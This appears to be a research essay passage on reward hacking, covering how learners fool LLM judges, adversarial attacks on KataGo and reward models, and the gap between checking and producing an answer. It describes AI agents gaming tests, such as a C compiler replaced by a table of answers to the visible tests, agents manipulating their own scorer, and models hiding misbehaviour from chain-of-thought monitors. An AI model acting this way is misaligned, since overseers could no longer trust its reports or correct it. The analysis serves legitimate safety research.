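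The accepted errors were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic mistake, and looked nothing like the lone brackets and stock phrases that Lyu and colleagues planted. In a problem about how many pictures three children drew altogether, the learner correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and still got a high score from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

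The learners also showed little of the early improvement that Gao and colleagues saw. No pairing raised average accuracy on the held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points. The smaller learner's accuracy stayed flat under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but fell from 33 to 9 per cent under the 1.5-billion-parameter one and to 2 per cent under the smallest OLMo judge. As a control, Wang rewarded both learners for answers that matched the reference. The larger learner then gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress in the other runs was due to the judges. The smaller learner made no detectable gain even with correct rewards, so its failure to improve under the judges may not have been due to them, though its steep declines are still evidence against them.

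To measure a judge's quality, Wang used AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and these judges ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 before training. The capability gap was the judge's AUC minus the learner's accuracy, both converted to log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

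Across the 12 pairings, hacking was shallower when the judge was better (rank correlation −0.69, 95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The depth of hacking correlated more weakly with the capability gap (−0.30), and that interval included zero.

Two comparisons set these explanations directly against each other. In each, the pairing with the larger gap has the worse judge:

| Learner | Qwen2.5 judge | Capability gap | Steps to reach depth 0.3 | Depth in steps 101–150 |
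|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 |

The learner fooled the judge sooner and more deeply in the first row than in the second, and in the third than in the fourth. The first and third rows have the larger gaps, so if the gap determined how long a judge held out, those judges should have held out at least as long as the other two. Wang specified both comparisons before training anything against the 3-billion-parameter judge, but added the depth figures and the 0.3 threshold later. At the original threshold of 0.5, the differences in speed are in the same direction.

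This is the most direct evidence so far that the judge's own quality matters more than the gap, but it does not rule out the gap. For a given learner, the second term of the gap is constant, so gap and AUC rank the judges in the same order. The two measures can disagree only in comparisons that involve both learners. With two learners and 12 pairings, the interval for the difference between the two measures' correlations with depth ran from −0.95 to 0.00. The interval for the difference between their correlations with speed also touched zero.

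AUC also has limits as a predictor of depth. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had nearly the same AUC with the smaller learner, 0.844 and 0.842, but ended at depths of 0.82 and 0.67. AUC correctly ranked the depths of three judges that Wang held back for a blind test, but random guessing would do so one time in six.

Premise 2 is most worrying when the learner is more capable than the judge, and the experiment barely covers that case. The only judge smaller than the learner had 0.6 billion parameters to the learner's 1.5 billion, but it solved almost as many of the held-out problems (58.5 per cent against 61 per cent). That judge ended at a depth of 0.98, and a judge the same size as the learner ended at the same depth, within the margin of error, so there was almost no room for a difference to appear.

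The study also has more ordinary limits. All the models were small, the judges answered without writing out their reasoning, and each pairing had only two to four runs on one kind of problem. Wang chose the measure of depth after seeing some of the results, and the correlations were computed after the training runs had finished. He is the sole author, and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and drafted the manuscript under his direction. He says he checked all the figures and numbers. Other researchers need to replicate the result, preferably with learners that clearly outperform their judges.

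### Larger judges for creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used larger models and a task with no correct answers. (The ICLR 2026 conference rejected an earlier version.) The gold rater was a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. The researchers used its verdicts to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These judges then chose between pairs of newly written stories to train learners of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

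Each learner received an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often the gold rater preferred its stories. A learner with 4 billion parameters reached best ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719 under judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On the usual Elo scale, the 231-point gap means that the learner trained under the largest judge would win about 79 per cent of comparisons with the one trained under the smallest. So increasing the judge's size continued to help even after the judge was larger than the learner. These judges gave only a verdict. Among judges that wrote out their reasoning first, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

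Learner size had an effect here that Gao and colleagues did not find. When trained against a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, the two smallest learners were still near their best when the measurements ended around step 460. The 4-billion-parameter learner peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at about step 130. A more capable learner may have begun exploiting the judge's weaknesses sooner, as the gap explanation predicts. However, the largest learner also reached the highest peak, and against a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only verdicts, larger learners ended up with better ratings.

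### When the more accurate rater trains the worse learner

At every size, the reasoning judges in this study were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at choosing between two human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the learner trained by the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not have caused the reversal.

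Comparing versions of one judge from different points in its training avoids that problem. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a reasoning judge during training. Its accuracy rose from 79.2 per cent after 250 steps to 82.3 per cent after 300, but the 250-step copy trained the better learner. The extra training on human-written stories had apparently made the judge better at judging those stories but worse at judging stories written by learners. This is only one comparison in one setting, but the result is as expected from the distinction between average accuracy and robustness.

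The gold rater may itself have been fooled, which adds uncertainty to all of these results. In one of the settings where the verdict-only judge did better, 94 per cent of the stories from the learner's highest-rated stage began with the same line. The gold rater was also a verdict-only judge from the same model family, so it may have shared weaknesses with the judges it favoured. A different model from that family, with 235 billion parameters, compared outputs from two of the settings and preferred those of the learner trained by the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. The experiments therefore show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test does not determine how highly the gold rater scores the learner it trains. They are weaker evidence that readers would prefer the stories the gold rater scored higher.

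In mathematics, where the correct answer is not in doubt, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2026), by Huang and colleagues, found that learners still hacked the more accurate model-based checkers, especially fine-tuned ones. Wang cites this result as his reason for limiting his finding about AUC to judges used without special training. Fine-tuning a judge on labelled answers can raise its accuracy on similar answers while leaving or creating weaknesses elsewhere, so a fine-tuned judge's measured quality may be a poorer guide to how well it resists hacking.

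A rater can also be accurate, free of exploitable flaws, and still teach very little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the rater puts in the right order. This ignores how far apart the scores are, whereas the update depends on exactly that. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

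$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\big]\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is that of the rater's scores over answers the starting learner is likely to give, averaged over the training prompts. If the rater scores all of those answers nearly alike, the learner has almost nothing to go on.

A rater could order every possible answer correctly on a scale from −1 to 1, but give gibberish −1 and all competent answers between 0.99 and 1. If half of a learner's answers score 0.99 and half score 1, the variance of the scores is 0.000025. A cruder rater that gives the same two kinds of answer 0 and 1 produces a variance of 0.25, which is 10,000 times as large. The minimum training time in the formula is about 22 times as long with the perfectly accurate rater as with the cruder one.

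Razin and colleagues also prove an extreme version for a simplified learner that can adjust the probability of each answer separately. For any starting point, there is a perfectly accurate rater that raises true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with some rater that puts nearly every pair of answers in the wrong order. This is possible because the inaccurate rater could score one excellent answer far above all the others and rank the rest backwards. With N possible answers, it would order only 2/N of the pairs correctly but still move the learner towards the excellent answer.

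These proofs assume exact updates, which real training only approximates from samples. But Razin and colleagues found the predicted link between variance and speed in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, a learner trained on an imperfect rater with high variance did better than one trained on the true reward.

This problem is different from reward hacking, since a rater whose scores barely vary offers little reward for exploiting anything. But it makes the choice of rater depend on the learner. A rater that gives all competent answers similar scores would work well while the learner still produces gibberish half the time, and badly once the learner no longer does. A leaderboard that ranks raters by accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't show when a learner has reached that point.

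## Why superhuman skill can leave exploitable flaws

Premise 2 makes an exception for a rater that is much smarter than the learner, assuming that such a rater has few flaws the learner can exploit. None of the raters in these experiments was far more capable than a person, so the experiments can't test that assumption. The board game Go offers a better test, because Go programs have played far better than any human for years, and researchers have trained much weaker players to beat them.

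### Average skill and the attacker's choice of input

Training reduces a model's average error over the inputs it happens to meet. Write p(x) for how often input x comes up and e(x) for the model's error on it. Training lowers the first of these quantities, while an attacker who chooses the input can cause the second:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,e(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_x e(x)$$

An input that comes up once in a billion times has almost no effect on a model's average performance, however badly the model handles it. A model can therefore become extremely skilled and remain completely wrong about some rare kind of input.

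Inputs that are rare in ordinary play can be easy for an attacker to reach. Suppose a Go position arises only if one player makes 20 particular choices, and an ordinary player would make each of them half the time. The position then occurs in about one game in a million. An attacker who always makes those choices reaches it in every game, provided the opponent's replies don't prevent it.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

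In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position, and its search uses the network to look ahead. Go programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at about 128 visits or more.

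"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes training a new network, starting from random weights, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see the network's weights. A random network would lose every game against the full program, so training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

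The first attacker used 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, and so ending the game, while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got an attacker that lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It used about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and it also beat the unpatched program:

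| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it can beat KataGo, so strength at Go doesn't form a single scale on which the higher player always wins. The attacker only has to play well in positions that lead to KataGo's mistake, and it practised against an opponent that never changed. KataGo has to correctly judge any position an opponent might create, and Go has about 10^172 possible positions.

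KataGo learned by playing against itself. This removes weaknesses that a copy of KataGo would find and exploit. But if neither copy builds such rings and attacks them, the training games contain little evidence that the rings are in danger. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, and often until one move before. The network overrates certain positions that the attacker has learned to produce, which is the same kind of mistake a rater makes. Search helped only partly because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

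Two other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's flaw. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

### What the defences stopped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The ring attacker lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023, even when that version used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about 50 per cent more compute, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

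Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo's defence after more than twice as much of this training, along with two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The other used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design, which may judge groups of stones too locally. New or retrained attackers beat all three:

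| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Lures KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
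| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The training defences worked against attacks the program had already seen. In the nine-round series, a defended version with enough search typically beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the defences did not generalise well. A ring with a different shape or different stones inside could be a new problem for the network, even though the various ring attacks look much alike to a human and are equally easy to avoid.

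The defences also increased the compute needed for a successful attack. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5 per cent of the defended program's training compute and did well at 512 visits, but its win rate at 4,096 visits levelled off at only 4 per cent. The last attacker in the series could still win at high search, but it took 26 per cent of the defender's compute to train. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that generating varied attacks with less compute might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

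### From Go programs to raters

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation that took part in both Go studies, discussed what such flaws mean for AI alignment in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published before the defence results. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on a second model to train or check it. FAR.AI argues that the second model will have flaws and that the main system is likely to exploit them when it has both the ability and the incentive. The incentive is strongest when the second model's score is the reward, because training then rewards exploiting those flaws.

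The post's best guess is that a moderately resourced attacker can exploit every current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. Image classifiers were still easy to fool almost a decade after researchers first described the problem, despite intense work on defences. Making classifiers more robust also seemed to make them less accurate. A classifier with one of the best defences in 2022 labelled 84 per cent of unaltered images correctly, a level undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. If this trade-off is general, the most capable systems at any given time may be especially easy to exploit, because their developers have given up less accuracy for robustness.

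FAR.AI estimated a 20 per cent chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45 per cent chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that they never will. On these odds, there is an 80 per cent chance that the helpers for the first transformative systems will be exploitable. FAR.AI presents the figures as subjective judgements, and it counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. A rater could meet this standard and still overrate long or flattering answers. The chance of a rater with no exploitable flaws should therefore be lower than these odds suggest, though some of the remaining flaws might do little harm.

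The post also gives reasons to doubt its own conclusion. Greater capability often improves robustness. For example, pre-training makes image classifiers harder to fool. KataGo struggles with positions that require careful counting, so its flaws may reflect gaps in understanding that a more intelligent system wouldn't have. Cryptography is a hopeful precedent. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for a long time, but an encryption standard adopted in 2001 has survived intense scrutiny. FAR.AI finds these possibilities plausible but doubts they will come true within a decade, because the previous decade brought so little progress.

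The Go results probably also overstate how exploitable raters are in reinforcement learning. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker trained. Developers often leave a rater fixed too, but they can correct it once they notice exploitation. FAR.AI agrees that this is a real advantage, but warns that a learner may find new flaws faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people as well.

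The Go attacker also had little chance of winning by playing better than KataGo, since it was a new network with less than a sixth of KataGo's training. A learner can often raise its score by doing the task better, so the Go experiments resemble training on tasks that the learner can hardly ever do.

The attacker also had an unusually easy way to find the flaw. By practising against weak versions of KataGo, it could win some games long before it could beat the full program. A learner that starts against a strong judge that only accepts or rejects answers gets no reward for almost fooling the judge. A much smarter rater could therefore have flaws and still be safe to train against, if its greater skill makes those flaws too rare to turn up in a training run.

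### Larger language models under attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger language models are harder to fool in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned models from two families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, to classify text, then used automated attacks that add a short string to the input to change the model's verdict. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a model couldn't score low just because it was bad at the task.

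In the older family, an attack on film reviews fooled the smallest model almost every time but the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam detection, however, one model was easier to fool than another a fiftieth of its size, and on comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Two of the tasks were closest to a rater's job because they used human preferences between AI answers. In the newer family, larger models were somewhat harder to fool when judging harmlessness, but not clearly harder to fool when judging helpfulness.

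Training on successful attacks had a more reliable effect. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attacker's success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. For a model of a given size, the compute that an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate grows roughly as

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

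where C_defence is the compute spent on this training. With s at 0.5, for illustration, a defender who spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both double their spending, the attacker gains ground.

However, each increase in model size shifted the curve in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues say that attacking could eventually take more resources than defending if the trend continues, but their largest models were far smaller than frontier systems. After training on attacks that added a string at the very end of the prompt, larger models were also better at resisting attacks that put the string near the end. No model reliably resisted attacks that put it at the beginning. As in Go, training on one form of attack gave limited protection against another.

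Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models directly. They took answers that people had rejected and made small edits until the reward model scored them above the preferred answer. Each attack could take up to 512 steps and try 256 edited versions at each step. Against a reward model with 3 billion parameters, this succeeded for 93 to 99 per cent of the rejected answers, depending on how the program chose its edits. They then trained the same kind of reward model to resist several attacks at once:

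| How the program chose its edits | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to characters and words | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
| Guided by the model's internal calculations | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible word substitutions | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |

(A failed attack counts as 512 steps.) The hardened model's average accuracy on two sets of preference comparisons was 62.9 per cent, against 63.3 per cent for the original, a much smaller drop than FAR.AI reported for image classifiers. The weakest result was against plausible substitutions, which may be the attack most like what a learner would write.

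The hardened raters were also better for training. Learners with 8 billion parameters drifted less from their starting point when trained against them. A separate LLM judge narrowly preferred these learners' answers to those of a learner trained against the ordinary rater. In one comparison, it chose them 46.3 per cent of the time and the other learner's answers 42.6 per cent, with the rest ties. The most strongly hardened rater was slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting held-out preferences, but still trained a better learner. So robustness seems to improve a rater in ways that average accuracy doesn't measure.

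Other tests show clearer benefits from size. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 language models that learned tasks from examples in their prompts, and found models with greater capacity generally tolerated more adversarial changes to those prompts. This held only for models that got at least 70 per cent of the unaltered tasks right, and very deep models benefited less. One model with 1.3 billion parameters tolerated fewer changes than a shallower one with 590 million.

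*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted mistakes in chains of reasoning. The smallest models scored about 0.42 for resistance to arithmetic errors, where 1 is complete resistance, and those with over 500 billion parameters scored between 0.8 and 0.9. This is encouraging, because arithmetic slips were among the errors that fooled the small mathematics judges in Haosen Wang's experiment. But the researchers chose these mistakes in advance, whereas a model being trained would gradually move towards whichever mistakes a larger judge still missed.

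### More time to think

A language model can also use more compute on each verdict by reasoning for longer, much as KataGo can search further before it moves. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, harder to attack in many settings, though not all, without any training on attacks. Larger pre-training runs had until then brought little or no improvement in robustness. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance, so there may be no trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

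In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning can make smaller open models more robust too. But when an attacker had access to the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A learner that receives only the judge's score doesn't have that access, though it might if developers also gave it the judge's written criticism.

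The benefit of extra reasoning may also depend on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studied models that process both images and text, and found that one with only light training against attacks gained little from extra reasoning when the attack was strong.

This kind of defence can take a lot of computation when the underlying judgement is wrong. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times as much, reduced the ring attacker's win rate only from 97 to 72 per cent. At 10 million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, while a rater in reinforcement learning may have to score tens of thousands of answers in a single run.

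## When a rater can be weaker than the learner

Longer reasoning can improve a judge that has to work out for itself whether an answer is right, but it takes a lot of compute. On some tasks, the rater doesn't have to do this. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a rater can be far less capable than the learner without giving the learner anything to exploit, which contradicts premise 2.

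### Checking and producing

A program of a few lines can rate a learner that factors numbers better than any mathematician. Suppose the learner must find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. It answers 83 and 97, and the rater only has to multiply them. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, while finding one of them from the product by trying every possible divisor could take about 10^100 attempts. There are much faster ways to factor, but no known method for ordinary computers is nearly as fast as multiplying.

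The check also catches every wrong answer, because a wrong answer either gives the wrong product or breaks the rule that both numbers must be greater than 1. If the programmer forgets that rule, the learner can pass every time by answering "1 and 8,051".

Formal proofs can also be much easier to check than to find. Mathematicians write them in a language that a computer can read, such as Lean, and every step must follow from earlier ones by a stated rule. A proof checker rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. It works without any insight into why the proof is correct, even though finding the proof may take years.

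Checking a large program for hidden faults is much harder. A single bad input shows that a fault exists, but ruling out faults by testing requires trying every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 10^22 years. If a fault affects one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. Developers can sometimes prove that a program is correct, but this requires a precise statement of what the program should do, and the learner or someone else has to supply the proof.

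Producing work can even be easier than checking it. A programmer can add a line that makes a program misbehave only when someone enters a particular password, and a reviewer may have to understand the whole program to find that line. The pictures with hidden messages in the Arbital example were hard to rate for the same reason.

### What the rater has to be able to find

A rater weaker than the learner is safe to train against if every wrong output contains an error that the rater can find at a cost it can pay. Write c(y) for the cost to this rater of finding the error in output y, counting it as infinite if the rater would never find it, and B for the most it can spend on one output. The condition is

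$$c(y) \le B \quad \text{for every wrong output } y \text{ that the learner can reach}$$

The rater must also accept correct outputs, since one that rejects everything meets the condition and teaches nothing.

A rater needs very little effort, c(y), to find the fault in any wrong factorisation y, so a stronger learner has no more to exploit than a weak one. When the task is to write large programs, a stronger learner may be able to produce faults that are harder to find, and the capability gap between learner and rater can matter again. Debate is meant to lower c(y) by having models argue for and against an answer in front of the rater.

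The budget for checking answers can be tight. Lyu and colleagues used 76,800 answers in a training run. Checking that many takes 53 days of computing at a minute each, and nearly nine years at an hour each. Developers can spread the work over many machines, but they still have to pay for all the computing time.

Checking is usually easier than producing, but that isn't enough to make a weaker rater reliable, because training moves the learner towards the cases where checking isn't easier. Even an error that is easy to find can get past a rater that doesn't look for it. In Haosen Wang's experiment, the 7-billion-parameter judge missed a wrong sum that a pocket calculator would have exposed.

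In practice the condition can be somewhat looser, since training can't reinforce a wrong output that never turns up.

### What different sources of reward leave open

Developers have several ways to produce a reward, and they differ in how many wrong outputs can get through:

| Source of reward | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows the rules and proves the formal statement | Whether the formal statement means what the trainers intended; bugs in the checker |
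| Reference answer | The final answer matches a known one | Bad reasoning and lucky guesses; mistakes in the reference or in the matching |
| Test suite | The program behaves correctly on the tested inputs | Every other input; code written only to satisfy the tests |
| Rubric (a list of criteria that a judge applies) | The judge thinks that the output meets each criterion | Qualities missing from the list; anything that merely looks as if it meets a criterion |
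| Bare judgement | The judge thinks that the output is good | Anything that can mislead the judge |

The order is only a rough guide. A thorough test suite for a small function may let fewer wrong answers pass than a reference answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, where a learner that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess is right once in a thousand times. A rubric can require three supporting sources, but a judge that can't look them up may accept three invented ones.

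Even a proof checker tests only part of what the trainers want. If the learner also translates the problem into formal language, it can add contradictory assumptions. Any statement follows from these, so the checker will correctly accept a worthless proof. An exact checker is also software that a learner may target. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In that incident, OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face also tried to manipulate the program that scored their task.

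Dearnaley suggests proof checking may be an exception, but he doesn't see how developers could build a rater for alignment with no flaws to exploit. No formal rule determines whether advice is honest or an action respects someone's wishes, so alignment training usually depends on a rubric or judgement alone.

The Chinese company DeepSeek took a similar view when it trained R1-Zero. It rewarded the model through fixed rules because it thought a neural reward model might lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. So the exception covers an important part of how developers improve reasoning at the frontier, and the four-step argument is too broad if it includes that part.

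### Programs that pass their tests and don't work

Test suites come between exact checking and judgement, and *SpecBench*, released in May 2026, measures how much they can leave open. It gives programming agents 30 tasks, from a reader for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a full description of the program and a set of tests that mostly exercise one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combine those features, without requiring anything that the description leaves out. If s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test the share of hidden ones, the "reward hacking gap" is

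$$\Delta = s_{val} - s_{test}$$

In a database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had brought in.

Every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. The gaps mentioned earlier were smaller, but never zero, for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This is evidence against a simple rule that smarter learners hack more.

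But the gap also includes failures that most people wouldn't call hacking. When the researchers inspected programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits. Most failures came from features that didn't work together or unusual cases that the code didn't handle. The agent that wrote the database had done real work but hadn't finished. So the smaller gaps may mainly show that stronger models are better at building whole programs, and they are little evidence of whether those models would be worse at finding tricks if training rewarded tricks.

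The agents' weights didn't change during these experiments. The agents revised their programs against the visible tests, and a search procedure chose which versions to develop further. This was enough to produce a very clear exploit when an agent was given the task of writing a C compiler. The agent first wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table containing the correct output for each visible test program. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher.

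More could go wrong in larger tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Ten features can interact in 45 pairs and 40 features in 780, so tests of single features cover a smaller share of the possible failures as programs gain features. The largest tasks also had about nine times as much code as the smallest, on average, but almost the same number of visible tests (54 versus 53).

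Adding visible tests that combined features helped only sometimes. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The researchers suggest that extra tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked a reason to, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

A judge that reads the code can catch some cheating that tests miss. According to the review of earlier work in *SpecBench*, LLM judges were better than held-out tests at detecting cheating on EvilGenie, a set of programming problems that let agents tamper with the tests. But on TRACE, a collection of 517 recorded runs with 54 kinds of cheating, GPT-5.2 detected only 63 per cent. Combining tests with a judge should catch more cheating than either does alone, but a learner would then tend towards whatever gets past both.

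### Knowing something the learner doesn't

A weak rater can make up for a lack of skill with information. Someone who creates a factoring problem by multiplying 83 and 97 knows the answer without being able to factor. A reference answer from a textbook gives a rater the same advantage, but the rater still has to use the information properly. Some of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested were given reference answers and still accepted a lone bracket as an answer, which a simple program that compared two numbers would have rejected.

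Hidden tests also give the rater an advantage, but it shrinks as the tests are used for the reward. The learner never reads the tests, but training reinforces whatever passes them. Each accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit of information about the tests, so a run of 76,800 answers can reveal up to 76,800 bits. A developer who wants to know whether the learner is cheating therefore needs some tests that never affect the reward.

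Tools let a rater replace judgement with a check, such as running a program, doing sums on a calculator or looking up a source. This makes many errors easier to find, provided the rater checks the right thing. A rater that runs a program, for example, still has to decide which inputs to try.

A rater's richest source of information may be the learner's own reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that if developers don't train this reasoning directly, it may contain things that training has taught the model to leave out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A weak rater that couldn't spot a hidden fault in a program might easily spot a sentence in which the learner plans one. The Arbital entry on informed oversight similarly suggested letting the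 overseer see the agent's thoughts.

Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading current models' reasoning detects misbehaviour effectively, but that this method may be fragile under other kinds of training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* adds that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing.

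### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning from its graders

OpenAI nevertheless aims to keep this information away from the graders that produce its training rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for the evidence about risk that developers should have before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could otherwise learn to evade monitoring.

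OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT stands for chain of thought) explains that if the reward depends on the learner's reasoning, the learner may produce misleading reasoning just to satisfy the grader. For example, a model rewarded for reasoning that sounds well-behaved could misbehave as before and leave out the incriminating thoughts.

A small calculation shows the appeal and the drawback. Suppose that a learner, before training, solves a task honestly in 30 per cent of its answers and cheats in 10 per cent. Its reasoning reveals nine cheats out of ten, but the rater can't detect any from the answers alone. Suppose also that training removes nearly all rejected answers and leaves the accepted ones in their original proportions, as the tilting formula implies for an accept-or-reject rater.

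| Honest solutions before training | Grader sees the reasoning? | Cheating after training | Cheats that the reasoning reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 25% | 90% |
| 30% | Yes | 3% | None |
| 0.1% | No | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | Yes | 91% | None |

On the easier task, cheating falls a great deal when the grader can read the learner's reasoning. On the hard task, a learner trained with that grader cheats in 91 per cent of its answers and never mentions it in its reasoning. If the grader can't read the reasoning, cheating is slightly more common, but anyone who does read it will discover the cheating almost at once and can stop the run. The example assumes that only selection changes how openly the learner reasons, and real training could be better or worse.

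Developers have broken the rule by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning to the reward function when Anthropic trained its Mythos model. These cases suggest that limited exposure doesn't ruin the reasoning as evidence, but they don't show how much exposure would.

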